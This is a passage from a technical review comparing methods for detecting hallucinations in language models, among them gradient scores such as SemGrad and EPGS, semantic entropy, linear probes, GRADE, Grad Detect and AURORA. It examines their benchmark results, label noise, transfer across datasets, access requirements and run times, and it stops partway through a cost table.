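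The subset probably includes many wrong answers that the model was not fully confident in. If all five samples had the same meaning for every question, discrete semantic entropy would be zero for every answer and its AUROC would be 0.5. Its AUROC is 0.761 on Natural Questions with Llama 3, so the samples must still vary in meaning in a way that predicts errors. Under the stricter definition of Tan and colleagues, semantic entropy performed close to chance or worse. No one appears to have tested EPGS on errors selected that strictly.

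TruthfulQA is also a relevant test because it covers popular misconceptions. EPGS had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.70 on it, while EigenScore and effective rank were below 0.40. But P(False), in which the model simply judges its own answer, was within about 0.01 of EPGS for both Llama 3 (0.689 against 0.699) and Mistral (0.647 against 0.658). Neither the SemGrad paper nor the EPGS paper includes the other's method as a baseline.

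EPGS needs one answer, two forward passes and two backward passes. Liew and colleagues report that on TriviaQA with Llama 2, EPGS took 263 seconds, the entropy scores took 123 and the hidden-state scores took about 2,850. EPGS used 15.6 GB of memory at its peak, compared with 14.0 GB for the entropy scores.

### The effect of the correctness labels

For the results above, Liew and colleagues labelled correctness with BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the model's answer with those of the reference. For the ordinary test, which includes all answers and not only consistent ones, they also used word overlap (SQuAD-F1). The table averages AUROC over the three main models and four datasets.

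| Score | BERTScore labels | Word-overlap labels |
|---|---|---|
| EPGS | 0.806 | 0.775 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.742 | 0.781 |

With BERTScore labels, EPGS is best in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. With word-overlap labels, it is best in six, and discrete semantic entropy has a higher average. Liew and colleagues attribute this to word overlap marking valid paraphrases as wrong. Word overlap does have this weakness, but Santilli and colleagues found that labels based on embedding similarity can also be biased by answer length. Using a language model as judge would be a better check, especially for the confident subset, where the paper reports results only with BERTScore labels.

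The paper's examples show that the labels can be noisy. For the question "What certificate is often earned after graduating high school?", the reference answer is "elementary school education certificate". Llama 3 answered "GED", and the paper lists this as a stubborn hallucination with a score of 102. A clearer example of a stubborn hallucination is the model's answer that the first teletext service was "Oracle", when it was Ceefax. That answer scored 87, while three right answers in the same list scored between 4 and 20.

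### Does the noise matter?

At the default setting, the norm of the noise is 8 times the embedding norm for Llama 2, 14 times for Llama 3 and 47 times for Mistral. Random noise in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to any given vector, so the disturbed embeddings of Llama 3 have a cosine similarity of only about 0.07 with the originals. The theorem requires a small disturbance, but this one is so large that the model probably can't read the question any more.

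Liew and colleagues varied the noise by a factor of 1,000. For Llama 3, the AUROC on each dataset stayed within a range of 0.03. They conclude that sharpness is a large-scale feature of the loss and report a fluctuation of less than 2% overall, but the Llama 2 results varied more than that. On SQuAD, its AUROC was 0.785 with the least noise, 0.692 at the default and 0.798 with the most.

A simpler explanation for the stability on Llama 3 is that the noise contributes little. If noise nearly erases the question, *g′* may be almost unrelated to *g* for any answer. One minus the cosine would then be close to 1 for every answer, and EPGS would rank answers by ‖g‖₂, an ordinary parameter-gradient norm. The paper doesn't report the AUROC of ‖g‖₂ alone, which would test this.

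Another ablation supports the same conclusion. Replacing the Gaussian noise with a single added space gave an average AUROC of 0.745 over two models and three datasets, compared with 0.751 for EPGS. Paraphrases gave only 0.703, although the stability argument behind SemGrad implies that they should work better. This ablation needs rerunning because one row is probably a mistake. The values for EPGS match those for adding "Please answer this:" to four decimal places in all six columns, and two such different disturbances would almost never produce the same six results.

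### Dependence on the entity recogniser

Isolating the entity keeps ordinary words from diluting the gradient. Without this step, the AUROC fell by 0.006 on TriviaQA, where answers are short, and by up to 0.082 on Natural Questions, where the model often writes full sentences.

The choice of entity recogniser matters about as much. Replacing the BERT-based recogniser with Llama 3 raised the AUROC on SQuAD from 0.692 to 0.769 for Llama 2, but lowered it from 0.774 to 0.738 for Llama 3. These changes are larger than most of EPGS's leads on confident errors.

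Many answers also contain no name. Two correct answers in the paper's examples are "troposphere" and "73", and SVAMP's arithmetic problems have numbers as answers. Liew and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits short factual answers better than code, creative writing or abstract reasoning, where an error may span a whole idea.

The mask could give EPGS an advantage unrelated to gradients, because the baselines score whole answers. The probability of the entity alone would be a fairer baseline. If that baseline did nearly as well as EPGS, most of EPGS's advantage would come from ignoring filler words.

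### Truth and frequency

The argument for flat minima depends on how often and in how many contexts a claim appeared in the model's training data, not on whether the claim is true. This suggests four cases.

| | Common in training data | Rare in training data |
|---|---|---|
| True | Flat, correctly rated safe | Sharp, false alarm |
| False | Flat, missed | Sharp, correctly flagged |

Liew and colleagues accept that EPGS may flag rare facts and argue that such caution is desirable when mistakes have serious consequences. They don't address common falsehoods in the same way, though their TruthfulQA results show that EPGS detects some of them.

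*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that some falsehoods closely resemble facts inside a model. Because "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together, a model may say that Obama was born there. To find such errors, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how far the output distribution shifted. They called an error "associated" if the shift was larger than the average for right answers.

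Cheang and colleagues found that 1,406 of Llama 3 8B's 8,787 errors were associated errors, which the model produced through much the same internal steps as facts. The probability of the answer separated these errors from facts with an AUROC of only 0.49, compared with 0.86 for other errors. Even classifiers trained on internal states reached only 0.58–0.69 on associated errors. These errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. Cheang and colleagues did not measure gradients or curvature, so their results make it plausible that common falsehoods lie in flat minima but do not show it.

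The prediction about rare facts has more direct support. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed weight directions with low average curvature from OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data. If a direction matters to only a few examples, the loss is flat along it on average, even if it curves sharply for those examples. The edited model kept 95–106% of its original accuracy on logical reasoning, 74–86% on factual questions without a supporting text, and only 3–16% on reciting memorised passages. Accuracy on companies' chief executives, among the rarest relations tested, fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities barely changed. Rare facts therefore seem to rely, like memorised text, on directions that matter to only a few examples.

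Common falsehoods may still be a minority of confident errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. If most of these errors were misconceptions repeated across the web, the two models should share more of them, although the larger model may have learned more of the right answers. Errors peculiar to one model are better explained by memorised noise, and EPGS has the best chance of detecting those. Grouping its results by the popularity of each question's subject would show whether it detects false answers or mainly obscure subjects.

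### GHOST

*The Digital Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced GHOST (Geometric Hidden-state Observation for Semantic Truthfulness), another method that separates confused from confident errors. It mainly targets confused errors, which it identifies by instability in the model's internal reasoning. For confident errors, it looks for hidden states that settle too early as they pass through the layers. GHOST feeds these geometric features and the output probabilities into a classifier, whereas EPGS uses a fixed formula. On four datasets, including HaluEval and PopQA, Mao and colleagues report that GHOST outperforms other white-box methods and is competitive with black-box methods, with over 90% less computation.

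## Do other internal signals work better?

SemGrad and EPGS both apply a fixed formula to gradients. Most other detectors that use a model's internals train a classifier on labelled answers. The classifier's input may be hidden states, changes in hidden states from layer to layer, or gradients. Reported AUROCs for some of these classifiers exceed 0.95, whereas SemGrad averages between 0.70 and 0.83 depending on the dataset. The tests differ too much for these figures alone to show which signal is better.

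### Trained and untrained scores

A classifier trained on labelled answers can learn facts about the dataset as well as signs of error. Suppose half the questions in a dataset are about sport, where the model is wrong 80% of the time, and half are about geography, where it is wrong 20% of the time. If we pair each wrong answer with each right one, the wrong answer is about sport and the right one about geography in 64% of the pairs. In another 32%, both are about the same subject. A classifier that recognises only the subject would rank the first group correctly and tie on the second. Ties count as half, so its AUROC would be 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. On a dataset with only geography questions, it would score 0.5. SemGrad has no training stage, so it cannot learn such a shortcut.

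Many tests also use answers that the model did not give. In a paired test, each question comes with a right answer and a wrong one, both written in advance, and the model processes each in turn. The classifier has to separate true text from false text. Semantic entropy gives both answers to a question the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. A paired test can make a probe look excellent and semantic entropy look useless, even if semantic entropy is good at predicting the model's own mistakes.

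### How far a linear probe gets

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input. The simplest kind, logistic regression, learns one weight for each entry of the hidden state. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared such a probe with twelve more complex designs, none of which did better.

The experiments used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and paired answers from TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets. The probe took the hidden state at the last token as input and was trained with a penalty on large weights. At the best layer for each model, its average AUROC was 0.952. Answer length alone scored between 0.51 and 0.61, so the probe was not just measuring length.

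To see why such a simple probe works, Lee and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for right answers from the average for wrong ones, and called the difference the mean shift.

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along the mean shift only | 0.834 |
| Logistic regression with the mean shift removed | 0.499 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
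| Logistic regression with a penalty | 0.952 |

The drop to 0.499 is almost inevitable, because a linear classifier has nothing left to separate once the right and wrong answers have the same average. The other directions may still help. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state is 1 for wrong answers and −1 for right ones, plus random noise, and the second entry contains only the same noise. The second entry cannot distinguish the answers by itself, but subtracting it from the first removes the noise and separates them perfectly. Linear discriminant analysis makes this kind of correction explicitly, using an estimate of how the entries vary together. It closes about 73% of the gap between the mean shift alone and the best probe.

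So looking for curved boundaries or special subspaces gave the complex designs no advantage. Lee and colleagues limit this conclusion to paired answers. They also found that the mean shifts of different datasets were roughly at right angles to each other, so a probe that follows the mean shift of one dataset would be of little use on another.

Other probes still use hidden states but change what the classifier predicts or which features it receives. Semantic entropy probes learn from sampled answers instead of correctness labels. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the hidden state at one layer with features that measure how much each part of the network contributes to changes in the hidden state across layers.

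### Switching off attention heads

One forward-pass score needs no labels at all. Each attention layer has several heads, which carry information between token positions in parallel. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, test whether an answer depends on a few of them:

1. Let the model answer by greedy decoding.
2. At a layer about 60% of the way through the network, switch off each head with a probability of 15%.
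3. Recompute the probability distribution at each token of the same answer.
4. Repeat this with 40 random sets of heads, and measure how much the distributions disagree.

The measure of disagreement is mutual information, which is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the separate ones. Suppose one set of heads gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "London" 0.1, and another gives the reverse. The average is 0.5 each, with an entropy of 0.693, while each separate distribution has an entropy of 0.325, so the mutual information is 0.368. If both sets gave 0.5 each, the average would have the same entropy but the mutual information would be zero, so the score measures disagreement that the entropy of a single output does not capture.

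A refined version reduces the score when the competing tokens are similar, such as "sleep" and "sleeping". It measures similarity by comparing the tokens' rows in the output matrix. SemGrad can also give less weight to some differences in wording, because its gradient depends on the same rows.

Kim and colleagues evaluated the score by the prediction rejection ratio. This ratio is 1 if discarding the most uncertain answers improves average quality as much as an ideal ranking would, and 0 if it helps no more than discarding answers at random. The table shows their results averaged over four models. Three datasets include a text that contains the answer, but for TriviaQA the model has to recall the answer.

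| Score | Answer in supplied text | Answer recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-path fragility, refined version | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Kim and colleagues predicted this pattern. Attention carries information from the supplied text to the answer, whereas recalled facts seem to be stored mainly in the feed-forward networks, which the method does not alter. The average advantage on supplied texts is small, and results vary widely between datasets. For Llama 2 7B, the fragility score was 0.69 on one of these datasets and 0.27 on another, compared with 0.47 and 0.50 for semantic entropy. Li and colleagues tested SemGrad only on recalled answers, so the two methods have not been compared on the same task.

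### How gradients become input for a classifier

EGH, a 2024 method, trained a classifier on embeddings and gradients, which it derived from a Taylor expansion. Three detectors from 2026 rely more heavily on gradients. The gradient for a model's weights has billions of entries, far too many for a classifier trained on a few thousand answers, so each method reduces it to a few numbers per layer.

GRADE, which Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE*, introduced, counts directions:

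1. Run the model on the question and compute a loss. Before the model answers, this is the entropy of the next token. Afterwards, it is the negative log-probability of the answer.
2. In each layer, take the gradient of the loss with respect to the last weight matrix of the feed-forward network.
3. Estimate how many independent directions the gradient covers, and how many the activations entering that matrix cover.
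4. Divide the number for the gradient by the number for the activations, and pass the ratios from all layers to a small neural network.

The estimate in step 3 is the stable rank of a matrix. It is based on the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in each independent direction. The version used before the answer divides the sum of the singular values by the largest one, so values of 4, 4 and 4 give a stable rank of 3, while 4, 2 and 2 give 2. The version used after the answer squares the values first.

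Wang and colleagues interpret the gradient as the knowledge the model would have to add and the activations as the knowledge it has already used. The ratio of the two also depends less on input length. On one set of questions, length had a correlation of 0.59 with the rank of the activations but only 0.18 with the ratio. However, a high ratio does not by itself indicate missing knowledge. At any single layer, the ratios barely differ between questions the model can and cannot answer, and only a classifier that uses the pattern across all layers separates the two groups well.

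Grad Detect compares the direction of a gradient with known examples. Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026), in *Grad Detect*, describe these steps:

1. Attach a fixed reply such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately" to the question, and compute the gradient of that reply's loss in each layer.
2. For a set of labelled questions, average the gradients separately for those the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or did not answer.
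3. Compute the cosine similarity between a new question's gradient and each average, layer by layer.
4. Pass the similarities to a small transformer, which predicts the category.

If the gradient for a new question is (1, 2) and the average gradients are (2, 1) for right answers and (−1, 2) for wrong ones, its cosine similarities to those averages are 0.8 and 0.6. The question therefore looks slightly more like one the model gets right.

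Grad Detect never takes a gradient of the model's own answer, so it would give a question about Australia's capital the same score whether the user received "Canberra" or "Sydney". With greedy decoding, each question leads to one answer, so a property of the question can still predict whether that answer is right. But the score estimates how likely the model is to fail on a question, and it cannot pick the better of two answers. It could also use the subject of the question as a shortcut to predict failure.

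Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *AURORA*, examine how an answer would change the weights if the model trained on it:

1. Add LoRA adapters, pairs of small matrices whose product adjusts a larger weight matrix while the original weights stay fixed.
2. Process a question with its answer, and use the gradients for the adapters to work out one hypothetical training step.
3. Compare each weight matrix before and after that step.
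4. Pass the comparisons to a neural network trained on right and wrong answers.

One comparison takes the cosine similarity of each row (and each column) before and after the step, then measures the skewness of these values, which is large if a few rows or columns change much more than the rest. The other, the rotation ratio, separates stretching from turning. If a weight matrix stretches its two main directions by 3 and 1, a step that changes these to 2.9 and 1.1 doesn't turn the directions, so the ratio is zero. A step that keeps 3 and 1 but adds 0.1 in both off-diagonal positions mixes the directions, and the ratio is 0.045 before AURORA multiplies it by a constant for convenience. Zhang and colleagues expect false answers to cause more turning because such answers fit less well with what the model has learned.

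| Method | Input | Labels | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemGrad | Gradient at hidden states | None | Yes |
| Attention-path fragility | Output with some heads off | None | No |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | Semantic entropy of samples | No |
| Linear probe | Hidden states | Right or wrong | No |
| ICR Probe | Changes across layers | Right or wrong | No |
| GRADE | Ranks of gradients and activations | Accuracy over repeated answers | Yes |
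| Grad Detect | Direction of gradients for a fixed reply | Right, wrong or no answer | Yes |
| AURORA | Hypothetical change in weights | Right or wrong | Yes |

### Benchmarks that give the answer away

A detector can also score well because the prompt contains the reference answer. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detectors, none of them based on gradients, on six question-and-answer datasets. They ran all 22 on Llama 3.3 70B and a few of them on eleven other models. The prompt includes the reference answer in four of the datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, a legal dataset and a paired version of TruthfulQA) but not in RAGTruth or HaluBench.

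As a control, they used a score based only on word overlap between answers, which requires no language model. The table shows the AUROC of this control and of some detectors with Llama 3.3 70B. SAPLMA is a linear probe from 2023. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's layer-difference probe uses the differences between hidden states at four layers.

| Score | HaluEval | TruthfulQA, paired | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
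|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap control | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Layer-difference probe | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The control also reached 0.89 on the legal dataset and 0.71 on MedHallu. Two methods designed for paired answers scored a perfect 1.00 on both HaluEval and MedHallu. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that such results reflect the wording of the prompts.

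The control is weaker evidence than it appears from these numbers. Its published formula compares the wrong answer with the reference, so it gives both answers in a pair the same score and could not tell them apart. The experiments presumably compared each answer with the reference instead. Such a score should do well on almost any dataset, because right answers resemble the reference. Its success is evidence of a shortcut only where the detector also has access to the reference.

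In a more direct test, the model generated its own answers to the HaluEval questions. The AUROC of the layer-difference probe fell from 0.96 to 0.62, so most of its original performance depended on the supplied text. The same problem affects AURORA, which uses HaluEval as one of its four datasets, and possibly the linear probe that Lee and colleagues tested on another part of HaluEval. It does not affect SemGrad's results on TruthfulQA, because Li and colleagues had the models answer those questions freely.

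The supervised probes are what survives. Across twelve models, SAPLMA and the layer-difference probe both averaged 0.88 on HaluBench, and on TruthfulQA they averaged 0.71 and 0.67. About 250 labelled examples were enough to bring them close to their best performance. Simply joining the hidden states of several layers worked as well as taking differences, which agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that complex designs add little. Even the result on HaluBench may owe something to wording, since the control reaches 0.77 there. (A diagram in the paper puts the control near 0.5 on both collections without embedded answers, which contradicts its own table.)

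Both probes failed on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on retrieved documents. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their table also lists 0.78 for a probe that measures how much activations vary between samples. If that value is correct, the dataset is hard but not impossible. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) had already attributed high scores on RAGTruth largely to a spurious correlation in the data. After the researchers controlled for it, the leading detectors did no better than supervised linear probes.

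The failures of the untrained scores are harder to interpret. The correctness labels come with the datasets, so the tested models presumably processed answers that other systems had written. There is little reason to expect a score for the model's uncertainty about a question to predict whether another system answered it correctly. The poor result for log-probability is more informative, because that score depends on the given answer. But log-probability scored 0.51 on the paired version of TruthfulQA, compared with 0.605 in Li and colleagues' tests on the models' own answers, so it too may work less well when the answer comes from elsewhere.

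### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A deployed detector will be used on questions unlike those it was trained on. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's transfer test, the layer-difference probe had an AUROC of 0.80 when trained and tested on HaluBench, but only 0.60 on TruthfulQA, 0.56 on HaluEval and 0.52 on RAGTruth. When they trained it on RAGTruth and tested it on HaluBench, the AUROC was 0.31. The probe usually rated wrong answers as safer than right ones, which makes it worse than having no detector. Dubanowska and colleagues likewise found that leading detectors based on hidden states performed close to chance on unfamiliar kinds of data.

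Zhang and colleagues argue that gradients transfer better because they describe how an answer relates to the model's weights, whereas hidden states also contain features specific to a dataset. They compared AURORA with HARP, a detector that uses hidden states, on HaluEval, HotpotQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD. They trained each detector on one dataset and tested it on all four. AURORA had the higher average in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and training dataset.

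Those averages include the dataset used for training, where both detectors do well. Without it, AURORA's balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracies on right and wrong answers) is about 0.80, compared with 0.76 for HARP, and AURORA leads in 13 of the 16 combinations. Its lead is largest when the detectors are trained on HaluEval. With Llama 3 8B, for example, AURORA then scored 0.75 on the other three datasets and HARP 0.56. HARP did better when trained on SQuAD with Qwen3 8B, scoring 0.91 to AURORA's 0.86.

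Neither detector transfers equally well to every dataset. Training AURORA on HotpotQA with Llama 3 gave an accuracy of 0.97 on TriviaQA but only 0.56 on HaluEval. The high accuracy on TriviaQA could come from a sign of error that the two datasets share, or from wrong answers that were constructed the same way in both. It is suspiciously high, since the best scores on models' own answers to TriviaQA have an AUROC of about 0.85.

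The version of GRADE that differentiates the generated answer transferred best. Wang and colleagues report that the version without an answer and a probe on hidden states both lost much of their accuracy even between TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two datasets of fairly simple factual questions. They also reworded the test questions and kept only those on which the model's success did not change. GRADE's accuracy changed less than the probe's, as expected if the ratio depends less on wording.

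### Does the backward pass add information?

In principle, the weights and activations fully determine a gradient, so a classifier trained on gradients could succeed because of information already in the activations. The practical question is whether the backward pass makes signs of error easier for a classifier to detect than they are from the activations alone.

Each of the three gradient detectors has a comparison with a probe on activations. The values are averages over the models in each paper.

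| Comparison | Measure | Gradient features | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE, six datasets | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Grad Detect, TriviaQA | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| AURORA, same dataset | Balanced accuracy | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| AURORA, other datasets | Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The large leads in the first two rows depend on weak baselines. In GRADE's tests, the activation probe was 76–78% accurate on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but its AUROC was only 0.48–0.53. A classifier with this combination usually assigns nearly everything to the more common category, so the probe had probably learned nothing on that dataset. Without MMLU, the gap shrinks from 0.12 to 0.09, which is still considerable. The labels also make the task easier than detecting ordinary mistakes. On most datasets, Wang and colleagues call a question answerable if the model gets it right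 in at least 80% of samples and unanswerable if it does so in at most 20%, which leaves out borderline cases.

Grad Detect's activation probe uses only the last layer, while its gradient features come from every layer. Lee and colleagues found the best hidden states near the middle of their models, and PARALLAX found them in the upper layers but before the last. The probe averages 0.73, below the 0.76 of the model's plain confidence, although Kamat and colleagues write that it outperforms every score based on the output. Grad Detect beats both, but a probe that does worse than plain confidence is a poor test of what activations contain.

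Across all four datasets and eleven models, Grad Detect's AUROC on correctness ranged from 0.78 to 0.86. It also predicted whether the model would answer at all with 94–99% accuracy, perhaps because refusals often start with "Unfortunately". Kamat and colleagues describe using half the data for the reference gradients and half for training, but they don't describe a separate test set. The results are also oddly regular. For every model, accuracy is 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points lower on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA, but TruthfulQA is so small that chance alone should make that gap vary by about a point between models. These results need to be replicated before they can count as strong evidence.

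AURORA's advantage on familiar data disappears against HARP, a stronger baseline. HARP scores slightly higher for all four models, by between 0.001 and 0.018. Zhang and colleagues gave AURORA a fixed cut-off and generally let the other detectors use their best one, which may explain part of HARP's lead. AURORA's lead on unfamiliar datasets is the best evidence that gradients contribute something useful. But the two detectors also differ in their classifiers and in how they normalise their features. In one ablation, removing the normalisation step alone lowered AURORA's average over the four datasets from 0.89 to 0.83, a bigger change than its lead over HARP.

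None of these papers tests whether adding the gradient improves a classifier that already has the activations and token probabilities. Grünefeld and colleagues ran a similar test with token probabilities alone, and the gradient added little. There is even less evidence for untrained scores, because Li and colleagues did not compare SemGrad with any probe on hidden states. It remains unproven that a backward pass adds information beyond activations. On the datasets a detector was trained on, a well-chosen linear probe is the strongest baseline. The argument for using gradients applies mainly when labels are missing or the questions change.

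## What access, time and memory does it take?

SemGrad requires backpropagating through the model, so anyone with an open-weight model and enough hardware can use it, but outside users of closed commercial models cannot. It takes less time than sampling ten answers, though the measured saving is smaller than the number of samples suggests.

### What each level of access permits

| Access | Scores it permits |
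|---|---|
| Text only | Discrete semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT |
| Token probabilities | G-NLL, semantic entropy, SAR, *ESI* |
| Activations | Linear probes, ICR Probe, ParaGrad at the output layer |
| Editable activations | Attention-path fragility |
| Weights with backpropagation | SemGrad, HybridGrad, EPGS, isotropic gradient norms |

A user who has access only to a model's text output can still sample several answers and compare their meanings. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists entailment models, language-model judges and embedding models as ways to compare them. All of these can run separately from the model that wrote the answers.

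Some interfaces return probabilities only for text the model generates, which is enough for G-NLL. *ESI* also needs probabilities for text the user supplies, because it appends the original answer to a reworded question. According to a catalogue by Heiervang Technologies, this feature is available in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models on a server, but not in OpenAI's interface.

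ParaGrad needs only the final hidden states and the token probabilities to compute its output-layer gradient. SemGrad needs the derivatives of the layers above the chosen hidden states, and so does HybridGrad, which includes SemGrad.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research computing service developed at Northeastern University, describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as black boxes in *The Fabric*. Outside users therefore cannot run SemGrad or probes on them, but may still be able to compute scores based on token probabilities, depending on what the interface returns for a given provider and model. Bakman and colleagues, for example, used token probabilities from GPT-4o-mini.

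The companies that run closed models have the weights, so they could compute a gradient score and return it with each answer. An outside user could pass the answer to an open-weight model and compute the gradient there, but the result would measure the open model's uncertainty.

### Hosted access to large open-weight models

Researchers may be allowed to download a model but lack the hardware to run it. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 GB for its weights at 16 bits each, which exceeds the combined memory of ten 80 GB GPUs. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that keeps such models loaded and lets researchers run experiments on them remotely. Users write the experiments with NNsight, an extension of the PyTorch software library.

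NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B and gpt-oss-20B among the available models. Access is free, but NDIF requires a US affiliation or a collaborator who has one. Researchers without either can still use the NNsight software on their own hardware.

It is unclear whether the remote service currently supports gradients. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list gradients among NNsight's features and describe the move from local to remote execution as seamless. A design sketch in *NDIF resilient ecosystem* also shows a remote user requesting a backward pass on a trillion-parameter model. But a third-party guide, Smithery's *nnsight remote interpretability*, states that remote execution does not support gradient access.

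The guide may be out of date. Its example calls the backward pass as an ordinary function, but NDIF's *nnsight best practices* requires users to open a special code block and save the gradients inside it. A researcher could check this by requesting one gradient from a small hosted model.

### Measured run times

*Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* reports times for Llama 3.1 8B on one 80 GB A100 GPU. The table shows the average seconds per question. Every row after the first gives the time added to ordinary generation.

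| | SciQ | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the answer | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| SemGrad | +0.25 | +0.26 | +0.20 |
| HybridGrad | +0.28 | +0.29 | +0.23 |
| SAR | +0.36 | +0.47 | +0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | +0.38 | +0.51 | +0.58 |
| Semantic density | +1.65 | +1.72 | +1.89 |

Semantic entropy adds 1.5 times as much time as SemGrad on SciQ, 2.0 times as much on TriviaQA and 2.9 times as much on TruthfulQA. Including the time to generate the answer, the total wait is only 1.3 to 2.1 times as long with semantic entropy as with SemGrad. Getting an answer with a SemGrad score takes more than twice as long as getting the answer alone. G-NLL adds almost no time, and on SciQ and TriviaQA it predicts errors at least as well as SemGrad on average.

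A GPU can generate ten samples in parallel, so they take less than ten times as long as one answer. On SciQ, generating ten answers in sequence would take about 2.1 seconds, but semantic entropy adds only 0.38 seconds. The GPU spends much of each generation step reading the weights from memory, and a batch of ten answers can share each reading. The batch still occupies capacity that a busy server could use for other requests, so these times may understate how much computation SemGrad saves.

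### Why another study reports a speed-up of 46 to 107 times

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* reports a much larger speed advantage for its gradient score on TruthfulQA. The times are in seconds per question on an H100, a newer GPU than the A100, and exclude the time taken to generate the original answer.

| Model | Gradient norm | P(True) | Semantic entropy |
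|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.12 | 7.14 | 11.29 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.08 | 5.37 | 8.94 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.06 | 3.06 | 5.24 |
| Phi-4 | 0.15 | 6.73 | 10.93 |

The gradient scores take similar times in the two studies, 0.12 seconds for Llama 2 7B and 0.20 for Llama 3.1 8B. Their speedups over semantic entropy differ almost entirely because semantic entropy takes 11.29 seconds in the Llama 2 study and 0.58 in the other. If it had taken 0.58 seconds in both, the isotropic score would have been about 5 times faster than semantic entropy on Llama 2, instead of 94 times.

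Most of the 11.29 seconds went into generating samples. Naive entropy, which uses ten samples without grouping them by meaning, took 10.67 seconds on the same model, so the grouping added only about 0.6 seconds. Sampling was probably slow because Grünefeld and colleagues generated the samples one after another, at about 1.1 seconds each. Longer answers and compressed weights, which the software has to expand as it generates text, could also have slowed it.

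The number of generations a baseline needs also depends on how it is defined. For P(True), Grünefeld and colleagues first sample five extra answers and show them to the model, whereas Li and colleagues only ask the model to judge its own answer, which needs no extra generations.

Kamat and colleagues time Grad Detect differently. For Qwen2.5 3B on an A100, they list 45 milliseconds for a forward pass, 92 with Grad Detect and 450 with semantic entropy. The last figure is exactly the time ten forward passes would take. But each sampled answer needs a forward pass for every token, and comparing the answers takes further time, so the 450 milliseconds looks like a calculation that leaves out most of the computation.

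They also report that processing 1,000 questions on a model with 3 billion parameters takes two to four hours, or 7 to 14 seconds per question. That time includes computing gradients for two fixed replies and building the reference gradients, but it is still far longer than 92 milliseconds. In Liew and colleagues' tests, the entropy scores took less than half as long as EPGS. A gradient method's speed-up is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports how it generated the samples and how long the answers were.

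### Why the implementation computes unnecessary gradients

SemGrad uses the gradient at one token position, but Li and colleagues compute it at every input position because of how PyTorch tracks calculations. PyTorch records the steps that lead to the answer's log-probability in a computation graph. Each layer in this graph outputs the hidden states for all positions as a single block, and the next layer takes the whole block as input.

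Selecting one position from the block afterwards creates a new object that no later layer has used. No path connects this object to the log-probability, so PyTorch cannot compute a gradient for it. Li and colleagues therefore request the gradient for the whole block and then select the position they need. They say this is the main reason SemGrad takes nearly ten times as long as the parameter gradient that HybridGrad adds. Some gap would remain even if they could request a single position, because that parameter gradient is taken at the output layer and does not have to pass through the transformer layers.

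A programmer could make the chosen position its own node in the computation graph by separating its hidden state during the forward pass, rejoining it with the others and passing the combined block to the next layer. PyTorch could then compute the gradient with respect to that node. This alone would save little time, because the backward pass through the next layer would still process every position in the block.

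Splitting the prompt would save more. Tokens before the chosen position cannot depend on it, so their contribution to later tokens is fixed. The model can process them without recording a graph, or reuse the key-value cache from generating the answer. This cache stores the vectors that attention reads from earlier tokens. Only the chosen position and the tokens after it need a graph:

```
with no_gradient():
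    cache = model(prompt[:position])
states, logits = model(prompt[position:] + answer, cache)
```

We can estimate the saving by counting token passes. One token pass is the arithmetic of taking one token through all the layers. Suppose the prompt has 40 tokens and the chosen position is fourth from the end, the position of Llama's opening marker in the usual template. Backpropagating to hidden states takes about as much arithmetic per layer as the forward pass, and SemGrad backpropagates through only the upper half of the layers.

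| Method | 10-token answer | 100-token answer |
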